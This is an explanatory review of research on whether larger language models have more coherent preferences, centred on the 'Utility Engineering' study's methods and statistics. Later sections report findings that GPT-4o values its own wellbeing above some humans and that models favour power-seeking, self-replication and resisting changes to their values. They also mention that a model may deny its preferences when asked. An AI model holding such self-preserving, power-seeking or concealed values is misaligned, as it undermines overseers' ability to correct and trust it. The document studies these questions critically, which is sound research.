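# Evidence on whether larger language models hold more coherent preferences

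## What it means for a model's preferences to be coherent

People increasingly leave choices to large language models, including negotiations and advice on household savings, and want to know what a model will choose in a case nobody has tried. One way to find out is to ask the model many either-or questions and check whether its answers are coherent, meaning that they all follow from one ranking of the options. For example, 500 options form 124,750 pairs, but if the answers are coherent, the ranking settles all the pairs, including the ones nobody asked about. If the answers follow no ranking, even a thousand of them are little help in predicting the next one.

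A model's preferences are coherent to the degree that its choices fit a single consistent ranking of options. Researchers still disagree about whether coherence improves as models grow. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that it does, and several later groups have tested the claim with other methods.

### Preferences, rankings and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another, such as preferring tea to coffee. The word means less when applied to a language model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) mean only that a model behaves as if its answers came from a ranking. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) likewise refer to dispositions to choose and leave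 aside whether a model feels anything.

Completeness means that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A diner who prefers soup to salad and is indifferent between two brands of mineral water has complete preferences over that menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who lacks complete preferences because they cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This differs from indifference because adding ten cents to one side would not settle the question, whereas ten cents off one brand of water would settle the diner's choice.

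Transitivity means that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The standard argument for it is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. If she starts with A, a dealer can trade her C, then B, then A again, and she ends with the same stamp and thirty cents less. Transitivity can still fail in sensible people when differences are tiny. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbours but anybody can taste it between the ends, so a person may have no preference between any two neighbours and still prefer one end to the other.

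A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. If someone prefers apples to pears and pears to plums, the function could assign them 3, 2 and 1, or 90, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. For a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with these two properties coherent.

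Expected utility extends the idea to gambles, where the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose a concert is worth 10 to someone, a dinner 6 and an evening at home 0. A coin flip between the concert and the evening at home is worth the average, 5, so this person takes the dinner. If the dinner were worth 4, they would rank the three evenings the same way but choose the coin flip. An agent can therefore rank sure outcomes without contradiction and still violate the expected utility rule, so researchers test the two separately.

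A stated preference is the option a model names when nothing follows from its answer, and a revealed preference is the option it picks when it must then act on the choice. The two often differ in people. For example, a man may say he prefers documentaries but mostly watch sitcoms. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, while Wang and colleagues had models carry out the task they chose. Some researchers use "revealed preference" more broadly, in the tradition of the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice alone. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) applies the term to a one-letter answer about a hypothetical investment portfolio. That answer is a stated preference on the definitions above, because no money moves afterwards.

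### Choices as frequencies

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices, prompts that present two options and allow only one as the answer. Mazeika and colleagues paired short descriptions such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". A single reply is weak evidence because a language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce A one time and B the next. The team therefore gave each model most prompts ten times and recorded how often it chose each option.

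They also swapped the order of the options, because models have a position bias, a tendency to pick the first or second option, or one letter, whatever it contains. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that when models chose between pairs of texts, position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret that split as indifference, because utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted other choices better. Buchanan and Foster offer some support. When they gave models two identical portfolios, most models put nearly all the probability on one letter, and Buchanan and Foster found that the bias did little economic harm elsewhere. But a 50–50 split also results when a strong habit of picking the first option outweighs a real preference, and averaging cannot distinguish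 that from indifference.

Researchers turn choice frequencies into a ranking by fitting a random utility model. In this model, each option has a typical utility, each choice adds random noise to both options' utilities, and the option with the higher total is chosen. A clearly better option is chosen nearly always, and a slightly better one a little more than half the time. Occasional reversals then count as noise and do not refute the ranking.

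Mazeika and colleagues use the Thurstonian form, in which the utility of option x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). If the disturbances are independent, the probability that x beats y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In words: take the gap between the two average utilities, divide it by their combined spread, and look up the result. Let x have mean 1 and y mean 0, each with variance 0.5. The variances add up to 1, whose square root is 1, so the gap is one unit of spread, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The first option wins about 84% of the time. Raise both variances to 2 and the spread doubles; the same pair of means now gives Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

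The Bradley-Terry form gives each option one score, θ, and no spread of its own:

P(x ≻ y) = e^θ(x) / (e^θ(x) + e^θ(y))

In the Bradley-Terry model, an option's chance of winning is its share of the two options' exponentiated scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give the first option a chance of 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73%, and reaching 84% takes a gap of about 1.67. The two models use different scales, so a Thurstonian gap in one study isn't comparable with a Bradley-Terry gap in another.

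The way language models produce text is related to Bradley-Terry. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token at random from a model's probabilities is mathematically identical to a random utility model, with the token's internal score as its utility and the temperature setting as the size of the noise. This identity holds only within one prompt, so it does not guarantee that a model's preferences are coherent across prompts. A single prompt cannot contain a cycle, because any list of scores is a ranking. Whether the model scores the kayak the same way against a horse as against a pay rise has to be tested. For portfolios, the answers from separate prompts mostly agreed. Twelve models scored between 0.857 and 1.000 on an index where 1 means that no chain of choices formed a cycle. Their strength of preference was less steady. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other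 two shifted the odds between those two in every model.

Held-out accuracy is the check closest to the practical question. It is the share of choices not used in fitting that the fitted utilities predict correctly. To compute it, Mazeika and colleagues reduce each pair to the option chosen more often, so an option chosen 55% of the time counts the same as one chosen 99% of the time.

Completeness is harder to measure from choice frequencies. Their proxy is the model's average confidence, meaning how far the frequencies lie from 50%. But a diner who is indifferent between two waters has complete preferences and would still score as undecided. Buchanan and Foster instead use "completeness" to mean the probability that the model answers with one of the permitted letters.

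All of this assumes that a model has one ranking of the options plus some noise. If the noise is the same for every option, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues tested this on seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using four sets of 50 items, several wordings and both orders of the options. They found violations too large to be chance in nearly all cases. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

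They propose instead that a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. Suppose a third of the answers come from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A, and a third from C, A, B. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. The majorities form a circle even though each ranking is consistent, which is the voting paradox that Condorcet described for elections. The test is limited, however, because the Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each option its own variance, which permits some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues count. That model does not permit a full circle among the underlying majorities, so the circle of the athlete, the executive and the old woman remains a problem for it.

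### How often chance produces a circle

The most common direct measure of intransitivity is the cycle probability, the chance that preferences among three randomly drawn options form a cycle. A cycle probability of 9%, for example, is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is easy to calculate.

Three options A, B and C make three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choices. Six of them are ordinary rankings. The other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. An agent that flips a coin for every pair produces each pattern equally often, so it produces a cycle 25% of the time. A cycle rate of 25% is therefore very bad, because it is what we would expect from an agent with no preferences at all.

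Now suppose the agent has a fixed ranking, A over B over C, and departs from it on each choice independently with probability p. The first circle requires it to get A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, which has probability (1 − p)² × p. The reverse circle requires it to get A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right, which has probability p² × (1 − p). Adding the two gives

p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

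If an agent departs from its ranking with probability p on each choice, independently of its other choices, the probability that its choices among three options form a cycle is p(1 − p). This is 9% at p = 0.1 and 25% at p = 0.5, where the choices are random. The curve is flat near the top, so an agent that departs from its ranking three times in ten has a cycle rate of 21%, close to that of random choice, though its choices still reveal a good deal about its ranking. The rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues give for their largest models corresponds to at most about one departure in a hundred choices. The formula is a simplification, since real departures cluster among options ranked close together, but it gives a sense of what the percentages mean.

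A low cycle rate does not by itself show that an agent cares about the content of the options. An agent that always chooses the longer description produces no cycles. An agent that always chooses the first option also produces none if the researcher always lists the options in alphabetical order, because A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. If the order is random, the same agent produces a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, on average.

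### What "larger" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers publish this number for open-weight models but mostly keep it secret for commercial ones. Buchanan and Foster list 8 to 70 billion parameters for the open models they study and give no figure for those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Studies that include commercial models therefore use a test score instead. Mazeika and colleagues use the word "scale" but order their models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. By 2026 many models scored near the top of that exam, so Wang and colleagues used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. The index combines several benchmarks, and the twenty models in their study score from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT 5.4).

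Model size and test scores are different variables. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters but different training, and a new small model can outscore an old large one. If coherence rises with test scores, the cause may be size, more or better data, or the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The test format may also matter. MMLU questions are multiple choice and answered with a letter, much like forced-choice preference prompts, so a model that handles this format badly could do poorly on both MMLU and the coherence measure for that reason alone.

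Comparing models of one family removes some of this. In the portfolio questions, the 70-billion version of Llama 3.1 scored higher than the 8-billion version on the transitivity index (1.000 against 0.994), but lower on the index of how steady choices stay when a worse third option is added (0.763 against 0.920). Two models can't establish a trend, but this pair shows that whether coherence appears to grow with size can depend as much on how coherence is measured as on how size is measured.

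### Consistent choices and consistent errors

So far, "coherent" has described choices that fit one ranking, but this literature also uses the word in a second sense. Other researchers measure error-incoherence on tasks with a right answer. This is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a repeated mistake. In this sense, a clock that is always ten minutes slow is coherent, unlike one that is fast on some days and slow on others.

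Neither sense of coherence implies the other. A model that picks A over B, B over C and C over A on every run is consistent between runs, but its preferences are circular.

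## The 2025 study that found coherence rising with model size

The claim that larger models hold more coherent preferences rests mainly on one study. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, posted *Utility Engineering* online in February 2025 and published a revised version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. The study became known for its reports about particular values, such as the unequal weight that GPT-4o gave to lives in different countries. Those reports depend on a more basic finding, that models' answers fit a utility function and that the fit is better in models with higher scores on the MMLU exam.

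### From 500 outcomes to a utility function

The team collected 500 short descriptions of things that could happen. Some are gifts ("You receive a horse"), some are work for the model ("You spend 6 hours helping an author edit and refine their novel"), and some are world news, from an athlete's new record to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The forced-choice prompt presents two of them as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

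How much a model values a piece of news depends on what it already believes. A model that believes cancer has already been cured would place little value on news of a cure. Mazeika and colleagues concede in the conference version that utilities from different models are therefore not perfectly comparable. They report little distortion in practice and leave a proper study to future work.

For each pair, the team drew ten answers in each order at temperature 1, the setting at which a model picks each token with the probability it computed. Doing this for all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The team instead asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7%, and chose them as they went along.

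The team starts with 500 random pairs, in which every outcome appears twice, and fits a rough set of utilities. They then select pairs they have not yet asked about whose estimated utilities are closest together (the bottom 10% of gaps) and whose outcomes have been compared least often (the bottom 20%). They favour close pairs because comparing outcomes with very different utilities reveals little about either. They put up to 500 of the selected pairs to the model, fit the utilities again, and repeat this for 17 rounds.

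The Thurstonian fit gives each outcome a mean and a variance, or 1,000 numbers for 500 outcomes. A computer adjusts these numbers until the predicted choice frequencies come close to the observed ones. For example, if a model picks the kayak over a coffee mug in 16 of 20 answers, the kayak's mean should exceed the mug's by 0.84 of their combined spread, because Φ(0.84) is 0.80. The kayak's mean also has to fit the model's choices between the kayak and everything else the team paired it with. There are nine observed frequencies for every adjustable number, so answers that followed no ranking would fit badly.

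For the held-out test, the team predicts that the outcome with the higher mean wins, because the formula gives x a better than even chance exactly when x has the higher mean. The variances therefore don't directly affect the test, which depends only on the ranking.

### Which models took part

The main text reports 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, but the appendix lists 33 for "most experiments", 28 of them open-weight. The smaller set appears to be the 18 open-weight models and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o) in a chart comparing the models' utilities with each other, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, the other two proprietary models in the appendix. The remaining ten are seven models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, Llama 2 70B, and two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. The dots in the plots against MMLU are unlabeled, so a reader cannot tell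 which models produced each trend.

Some of the study's results come from far fewer than its 33 models. The main test for utilities inside the network covers three Llama models, the comparison with random answers covers GPT-4o, and the checks on wording cover GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All 33 are chat models released in 2024 or earlier, so the trend does not cover the newer systems in use in 2026.

### What changes as test scores rise

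Seven of the study's measures relate to coherence. The table gives the correlation of each with MMLU accuracy. A correlation of 1 means all the models lie on a rising line, −1 means they all lie on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Measure | Direction as MMLU rises | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in a choice | rises | 0.87 |
| Cycle probability (logarithm) | falls | −0.79 |
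| Held-out accuracy | rises | 0.76 |
| Departure from expected utility, odds stated | falls | −0.87 |
| Departure from expected utility, odds unstated | falls | −0.68 |
| Departure from valuing states as means to an end | falls | −0.56 |
| Free-form answers that match the top utility | rises | 0.87 |

For the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues added a comparison between GPT-4o and a simulated model that answers by coin flip, to show how far the better models are from noise. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices and 50.3% of the coin flipper's. Average confidence was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the coin flipper. The coin flipper scores above 50% on confidence because twenty flips rarely split evenly; the average split is about 12 to 8. Confidence scores just under 60% therefore indicate no preference.

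The cycle figures are harder to interpret. The team gives a cycle probability below 1% for the largest models, but GPT-4o's reported logarithm converts to about 2.5%. GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score of the 21 models in the chart mentioned above, so the figure below 1% either describes other models or is too low. The coin flipper's figure converts to 33%, not the expected 25%. The treatment of ties might explain this, since twenty flips split ten to ten in 18% of cases. Both versions of the paper cite an appendix for the method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the preprint and limitations in the conference version. Despite these discrepancies, the difference is large, with GPT-4o's rate about a thirteenth of the coin flipper's.

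The team also looked for utilities inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the outcome's fitted mean and variance. For Llama 3.2 1B, choices predicted from the probe were barely better than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, they were nearly as accurate as choices predicted from the utilities fitted directly to the answers. A larger model therefore computes something that tracks an outcome's utility even when the outcome is presented alone. But a probe can succeed without the model using that quantity to choose. It could also succeed by detecting how pleasant a sentence sounds, which would be enough to distinguish the horse outcome from the asteroid outcome.

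### Gambles, means to an end and free answers

If a model follows the expected utility rule, its utility for a coin flip between $100 and $0 should be halfway between its utilities for the two sums. The team included such gambles in the forced choices alongside other outcomes to obtain their utilities, then measured the average distance from the predicted values. This distance ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0, with the better models at the low end, on a scale where the fitted utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3.

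This is a fair test because the Thurstonian fit doesn't guarantee the result. The fit estimates the gaps between utilities from how consistently the model chooses between sure outcomes, and its choices between gambles might not match those gaps. However, some of the improvement would occur even if models treated risk the same way. The distance compares estimated utilities, which are noisy when a model's answers are erratic, so it shrinks as the answers become more consistent.

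Other gambles came without stated odds. The team's example is a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. The utility of that outcome should be close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. Models with higher MMLU scores fit this pattern better too, though the correlation was weaker. The team takes this as evidence that models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula. They do not explain where the candidates' probabilities come from, and the result depends on them.

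To test whether models value some things as means to others, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small Markov processes, which are sets of states with fixed chances of moving from one to the next. Each has two starting states and two end states. In one, if Bob works hard, he has a 70% chance of a promotion with higher pay and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he does not work for the promotion, the chances are 20% and 80%. A model that values the starting states only for where they lead should value each at the average of its end states, weighted by their chances. If the promotion has a utility of 1 and burning out −1, working hard should have a utility of 0.4 and not working for the promotion −0.6. The team measured how far each model's four utilities were from the closest set that fits this rule. The distance fell as MMLU scores rose, but this correlation was the weakest in the table.

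As a control, the team replaced the chances with implausible ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely. The distances were much larger and no longer fell as MMLU scores rose. The team concludes that some of the models' utilities arise from causal links between outcomes. Whether that follows depends on whether the models saw the chances, which the description leaves out. If they did, a model that valued hard work only as a means should have rated it lower when the chances were reversed, and the control suggests that the models did not. If they didn't, the test shows that models rate hard work about as highly as its usual results deserve. A model could do this because it had read many sentences that praise hard work, without reasoning about Bob's prospects.

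The last test used open questions instead of two-option ones. The team asked, for example, which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave the top option more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 36.6% of cases. This matters because a utility function that described only replies of "A" and "B" would be of little use. However, knowledge could confound the result, because a model that knows which painting is the most famous may name it in both formats, and this kind of knowledge increases with MMLU score. The answers are also still stated preferences, because the models only say what they would do. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue about the study, *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, describes models as "optimizing for internally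 learned values", which is a stronger claim than a 60% match between two kinds of answer can support.

### Rewording the question

If a model's utilities changed with the typeface or the language, they would describe the prompt more than the model. The team therefore repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with variations that should not matter:

- seven languages (English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish)
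- changes in capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors
- different wordings of the question, such as "Which of these choices would you select?"
- different labels for the options, including 1 and 2, Red and Blue, and X and Y
- long software logs before the question, with a bug report, source code and the model's own patch

For each variation, they fitted a new set of utilities and correlated it with the others. They report high correlations throughout, unlike a baseline of randomly generated utilities. They also followed seven outcomes through ten points in a software task and found little drift. Changing the temperature barely affected the fitted means (correlations above 0.99), and the number of answers per question mattered somewhat more for GPT-4o.

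These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o's ranking is the result of one particular prompt, but they are only part of the evidence needed for the scaling claim. Both models come from one company and one generation, and neither is among the weakest in the study, so the checks do not show whether a small model's utilities stay similar after translation or a change of labels. The correlations also cover a wide spread of outcomes, so if the asteroid stays at the bottom and the $500,000 near the top, the correlation will be high even if many outcomes in the middle change places.

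### What "always pick A" means

Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as indifference, using GPT-4o's choices between a car and a sum of money as an example. The model consistently picks the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but at $3,000 it answers "A" whichever option is listed as A. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly leans towards "B" when it has no strong preference.

The researchers conclude from this, and from the better fit after averaging over both orders, that models have learned to express indifference by picking a fixed letter when they have to choose.

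A plain habit would improve the fit in the same way. Suppose two things add up to decide the answer: the utility of the option labelled A minus the utility of the option labelled B, which we can call d, and a constant pull towards the letter A, which we can call b. In Bradley-Terry form,

P(answer A) = e^(d + b) / (1 + e^(d + b))

Swapping the options reverses the sign of d but leaves b unchanged. Averaging over both orders therefore cancels much of the pull, which improves the fit whether or not the pull is related to indifference.

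Averaging can hide a real preference. Suppose the model prefers x to y by 1 and the pull is 4. Without the pull, the model would pick x 73% of the time. With it, the model picks x 99% of the time when x comes first and 5% when x comes second, which averages to 52%. In twenty answers this is very hard to tell from a coin flip, so the preference is recorded as near indifference. If the preference is 8 instead of 1, it overcomes the pull, and the model picks x about 99% of the time on average. A constant habit therefore produces the same pattern as the car and the money, where large differences decide the answer and the letter decides it when differences are small.

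Testing prices in smaller steps could help separate the explanations. Someone who is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $4,000, indifference would be a poor description. The cause could be a strong habit or a gap in the preferences, as with the person who cannot rank the pyramids against the giant panda and whose answer ten cents doesn't change. The example has only three prices, and averaging gives 50–50 in all of these cases.

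In the conference version, the team adds that order effects do no harm as long as the averaged answers fit a utility function well. That is reasonable for testing whether the answers contain a ranking, but less helpful for predicting behaviour, because someone who asks GPT-4o once to choose between the car and the $3,000 will get whichever option they listed first.

The habit of favouring one letter also affects the comparison between models. Mazeika and colleagues report that order effects become rare as models get larger. A small model with an orderly ranking and a strong letter habit would have low average confidence and many near-even splits, where chance would decide which option counted as the winner. It would score as less coherent than a large model with the same ranking and no such habit. Some of the rise in confidence and held-out accuracy may therefore reflect a fading letter habit,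 but the researchers do not estimate how much.

### Whether size is the cause

Size and MMLU accuracy rank these models differently. In the team's ordering by MMLU, Llama 2 13B comes below Qwen2.5 1.5B, a newer model with about a ninth as many parameters.

The study reports one correlation for all models together, but a trend within a single model family would be better evidence about the effect of size. The appendix lists two families that could be used for that test. Qwen2.5 appears in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 in seven sizes from 1.8 to 110 billion. The models in the study are also not independent observations, since the seven Qwen2.5 models share much of their training.

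Every model on the list is a chat model, so the study cannot separate the effects of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, from those of later training in following instructions. Mazeika and colleagues lean towards pre-training when they discuss a related result, that more capable models have more similar utilities. They suggest that the models learn similar values from overlapping text. Shared habits from the later training could also explain the result, and a comparison with models that had not had that training would have tested both explanations. Noise makes utilities look less alike, so part of the convergence may simply come from a drop in noise.

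Coherence may also rise because larger models understand the options better. To rank "The Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2% to combat inflation" consistently against a horse or a kayak, a model has to understand what the sentence means for people. A model that half understands it will rank it high in one comparison and low in the next. On this account the trend is real and MMLU is a sensible measure to plot it against, but the model is getting better at recognizing what people usually consider good or bad. The team instead suggests that models acquire values of their own as they grow. A better fit to a utility function would follow from either explanation.

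### How much easy pairs contribute

The held-out pairs are a random sample, according to the conference version. The outcomes range from global devastation to a new species in the Amazon, so almost any sensible rule would order many of the pairs correctly.

A hypothetical model could sort the 500 outcomes into five grades of 100 each, from terrible to excellent, always prefer the higher grade, and choose at random between outcomes of the same grade. Two random outcomes would have different grades about 80% of the time. The fitted utilities would correctly predict all of those choices and half of the rest, for a held-out accuracy of about 90%. Average confidence would be about 92%. Three outcomes could form a cycle only if they all shared a grade, which would happen 4% of the time, and random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of those cases, so the cycle rate would be about 1%.

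GPT-4o's figures were 92.0%, 90.3% and about 2.5%. The five-grade model matches them closely, although it has no preferences within a grade. Even a model that only sorted outcomes into good and bad would have a held-out accuracy of 75% and a cycle rate of 6%.

GPT-4o may still have more than five grades, since its answers about the car suggest finer distinctions, at least about money. A coarse ranking also has value, because a model with five reliable grades is more coherent than one with two. But the headline numbers don't distinguish a fine ranking from a coarse one, and fine distinctions matter most for the choices people would want to predict, such as one between two decent policies or two reasonable ways to spend a budget. The team deliberately selected such close pairs for the fit, but the study reports held-out accuracy only on the random sample. Plotting held-out accuracy on close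 pairs alone against MMLU would show whether larger models also rank these more consistently. Later researchers, who built pairs in which one option is better by construction, dispute that scale helps.

### From preprint to conference paper

Both versions use the same experiments and list of models. The conference version adds the coin-flip comparison, the statement about random held-out pairs, and a section on limitations. One limitation is that a utility function needs awkward devices, such as infinite values, to represent moral rules that forbid an act whatever the benefit. The conference version also moves the tests with Markov processes and free-form answers from the main text to the appendix.

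The conference version drops the word "genuine" from the phrase "genuine internal utilities" in the preprint's conclusion, but it also adds a bolder claim, that the work establishes "for the first time" that language models have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense. Mazeika and colleagues also added an explanation of that sense. A utility function describes whatever values an agent happens to have, and for a model that does not act on its own, the question is whether some utility function can account for its answers. The results best support this more modest claim, though a coarse ranking is enough for many of the pairs.

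## Unintended values and how models trade off lives

A coarse ranking predicts most choices between random outcomes, but working out how many lives in one country a model would give up for one life in another also requires the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Mazeika and colleagues used these gaps to calculate exchange rates, which became the most disputed numbers in their study.

### From utilities to exchange rates

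An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a model values as much as one unit of another. To find it, Mazeika and colleagues write outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in Japan and N might be 1, 10 or 100. They obtain a utility for each outcome with the forced-choice procedure and then fit a curve for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of the quantity, b is the utility of a single unit (because ln 1 = 0), and the slope a is how fast utility rises with quantity. Utility changes by the same amount each time N grows tenfold, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. The team drops any good whose curve has an average squared error above 0.05.

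The last step is to find the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. If X and Y have the same slope, the number of units of Y that matches one unit of X solves a ln N + b(Y) = b(X), which gives

N = e^((b(X) − b(Y)) / a)

Suppose one life in country X has a utility 2.3 higher than one life in country Y. With a slope of 1, N is e^2.3, or about 10, so the model values ten lives in Y as much as one in X. With the same gap but a slope of 0.5, N is e^4.6, or about 100. The table gives the rate for a few more slopes.

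| Slope a | Rate when the gap is 1 | Rate when the gap is 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 55 to 1 | 9,900 to 1 |

Exchange rates are therefore very sensitive to the slope. With a low slope, the model's utility changes little between saving 10 people and saving 100, so it takes a huge number of people to offset a modest preference between countries. The lower rows of the table are also more realistic, because the fitted utilities in this study lie roughly between −3 and 3. Within that range, a good whose quantities run from 1 to 1,000 can't have a slope above about 0.87.

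Dropping poor fits doesn't remove the problem, because a nearly flat line fits nearly flat points very well. A model whose preferences hardly depend on the numbers would pass the filter and produce an enormous exchange rate. Small errors in the fit also cause larger errors in the exchange rate when the slope is shallower. A curve at the cutoff misses its points by about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05). If the gap between two curves were wrong by that much, the rate would be wrong by a factor of 1.25 at a slope of 1 and 2.4 at a slope of 0.25.

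When the two slopes differ, the exchange rate also depends on the quantity. For example, if the slope is 0.5 for Japan and 0.4 for the United States, and the utility of one Japanese life is 0.92 higher than that of one American life, then one Japanese life matches 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives match about 3,150, or about 32 each. The team reports one rate per pair of goods.

### What the rates were for GPT-4o

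GPT-4o valued 1 Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives, and 1 atheist life about as much as 10 Christian lives. It also valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

The team also tested how models value the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems, measured in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described this as models valuing their "continued existence" above the wellbeing of certain humans. But a quality-adjusted life year measures health, which a chatbot doesn't have, so it is hard to know what GPT-4o was comparing. Many outcomes in the study address the model as "you", which refers to a person in most of the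 text a model learns from. A model that took "you" to mean a person would also rank "you" highly.

Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" these lives. But these are stated preferences, and other researchers have separately tested whether they affect what a model does.

### Values that many models share

For politics, the team collected 150 US policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and fitted each model's utilities for them. For comparison, Llama 3.3 70B answered the same kind of question in the role of more than 30 politicians and party averages. The team then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of answers differs most. The main direction separated left from right, and most models sat close together, in line with earlier reports that language models lean left. The politicians' positions are Llama's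 impressions of them. The correlation was 0.98 between Llama's versions of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between its versions of Sanders and Donald Trump.

The political cluster is one case of the wider convergence among models with higher MMLU scores, which also holds across model families.

The team measured patience by offering models a choice between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they found the sum at which the model was indifferent, then compared these sums with two standard curves. Under exponential discounting, money loses the same share of its value every month. Under hyperbolic discounting, it loses value quickly at first and more slowly later. For example, if $1,000 a year from now is worth $455 today under both, $1,000 five years from now is worth $19 under exponential discounting and $143 under hyperbolic discounting.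 GPT-4o followed the hyperbolic curve closely, and models with higher MMLU scores fitted it better. The team left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future. They also point out that people discount hyperbolically, so a model could have picked up the pattern from human writing. The result seems at odds with the idea that larger models are more coherent, because hyperbolic discounting is a well-known cause of inconsistency over time. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, but also prefer $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, and then switch to the $1,000 once the twelve months have passed.

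To look for power-seeking, the team scored each of the 500 outcomes by how much power it would give an AI and correlated these scores with the models' utilities. Models moderately favoured power that involves no physical force, regardless of MMLU score. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to disfavour coercive power, though a few still favoured it. A similar test covered outcomes in which an AI spreads copies of itself or of AIs like it. Most models favoured these moderately, and for some the correlation exceeded 0.5.

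The last of these tests concerns corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The team described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, then checked whether the model disliked the flip more when its original preference was stronger. This pattern was stronger in models with higher MMLU scores. The team interprets this as models growing more reluctant to have their values changed, but adds that it does not show current models resisting such changes.

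That trend has two other possible explanations. First, a small model's utilities are noisy, and noise hides any correlation, so the pattern would become clearer with size even if the underlying attitude stayed the same. Second, the strongest preferences involve the most extreme outcomes. A large flip might describe a future in which the model prefers an asteroid strike to a new species in the Amazon, and a model could rate that future badly because a system with such preferences sounds dangerous. Testing flips towards better values would help separate this reaction from a desire to keep its current values, because a model that only wants to keep its values would dislike those flips too.

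### What "unintended" means

Here, an unintended value is one that nobody deliberately trained into the model and that conflicts with what its developer says it wants. Mazeika and colleagues judge that values are unintended mostly from their content. For example, OpenAI presumably did not intend GPT-4o to value one Japanese life as much as ten American lives. They add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. The study doesn't trace any of these values back to the training that produced them, but there are three plausible sources.

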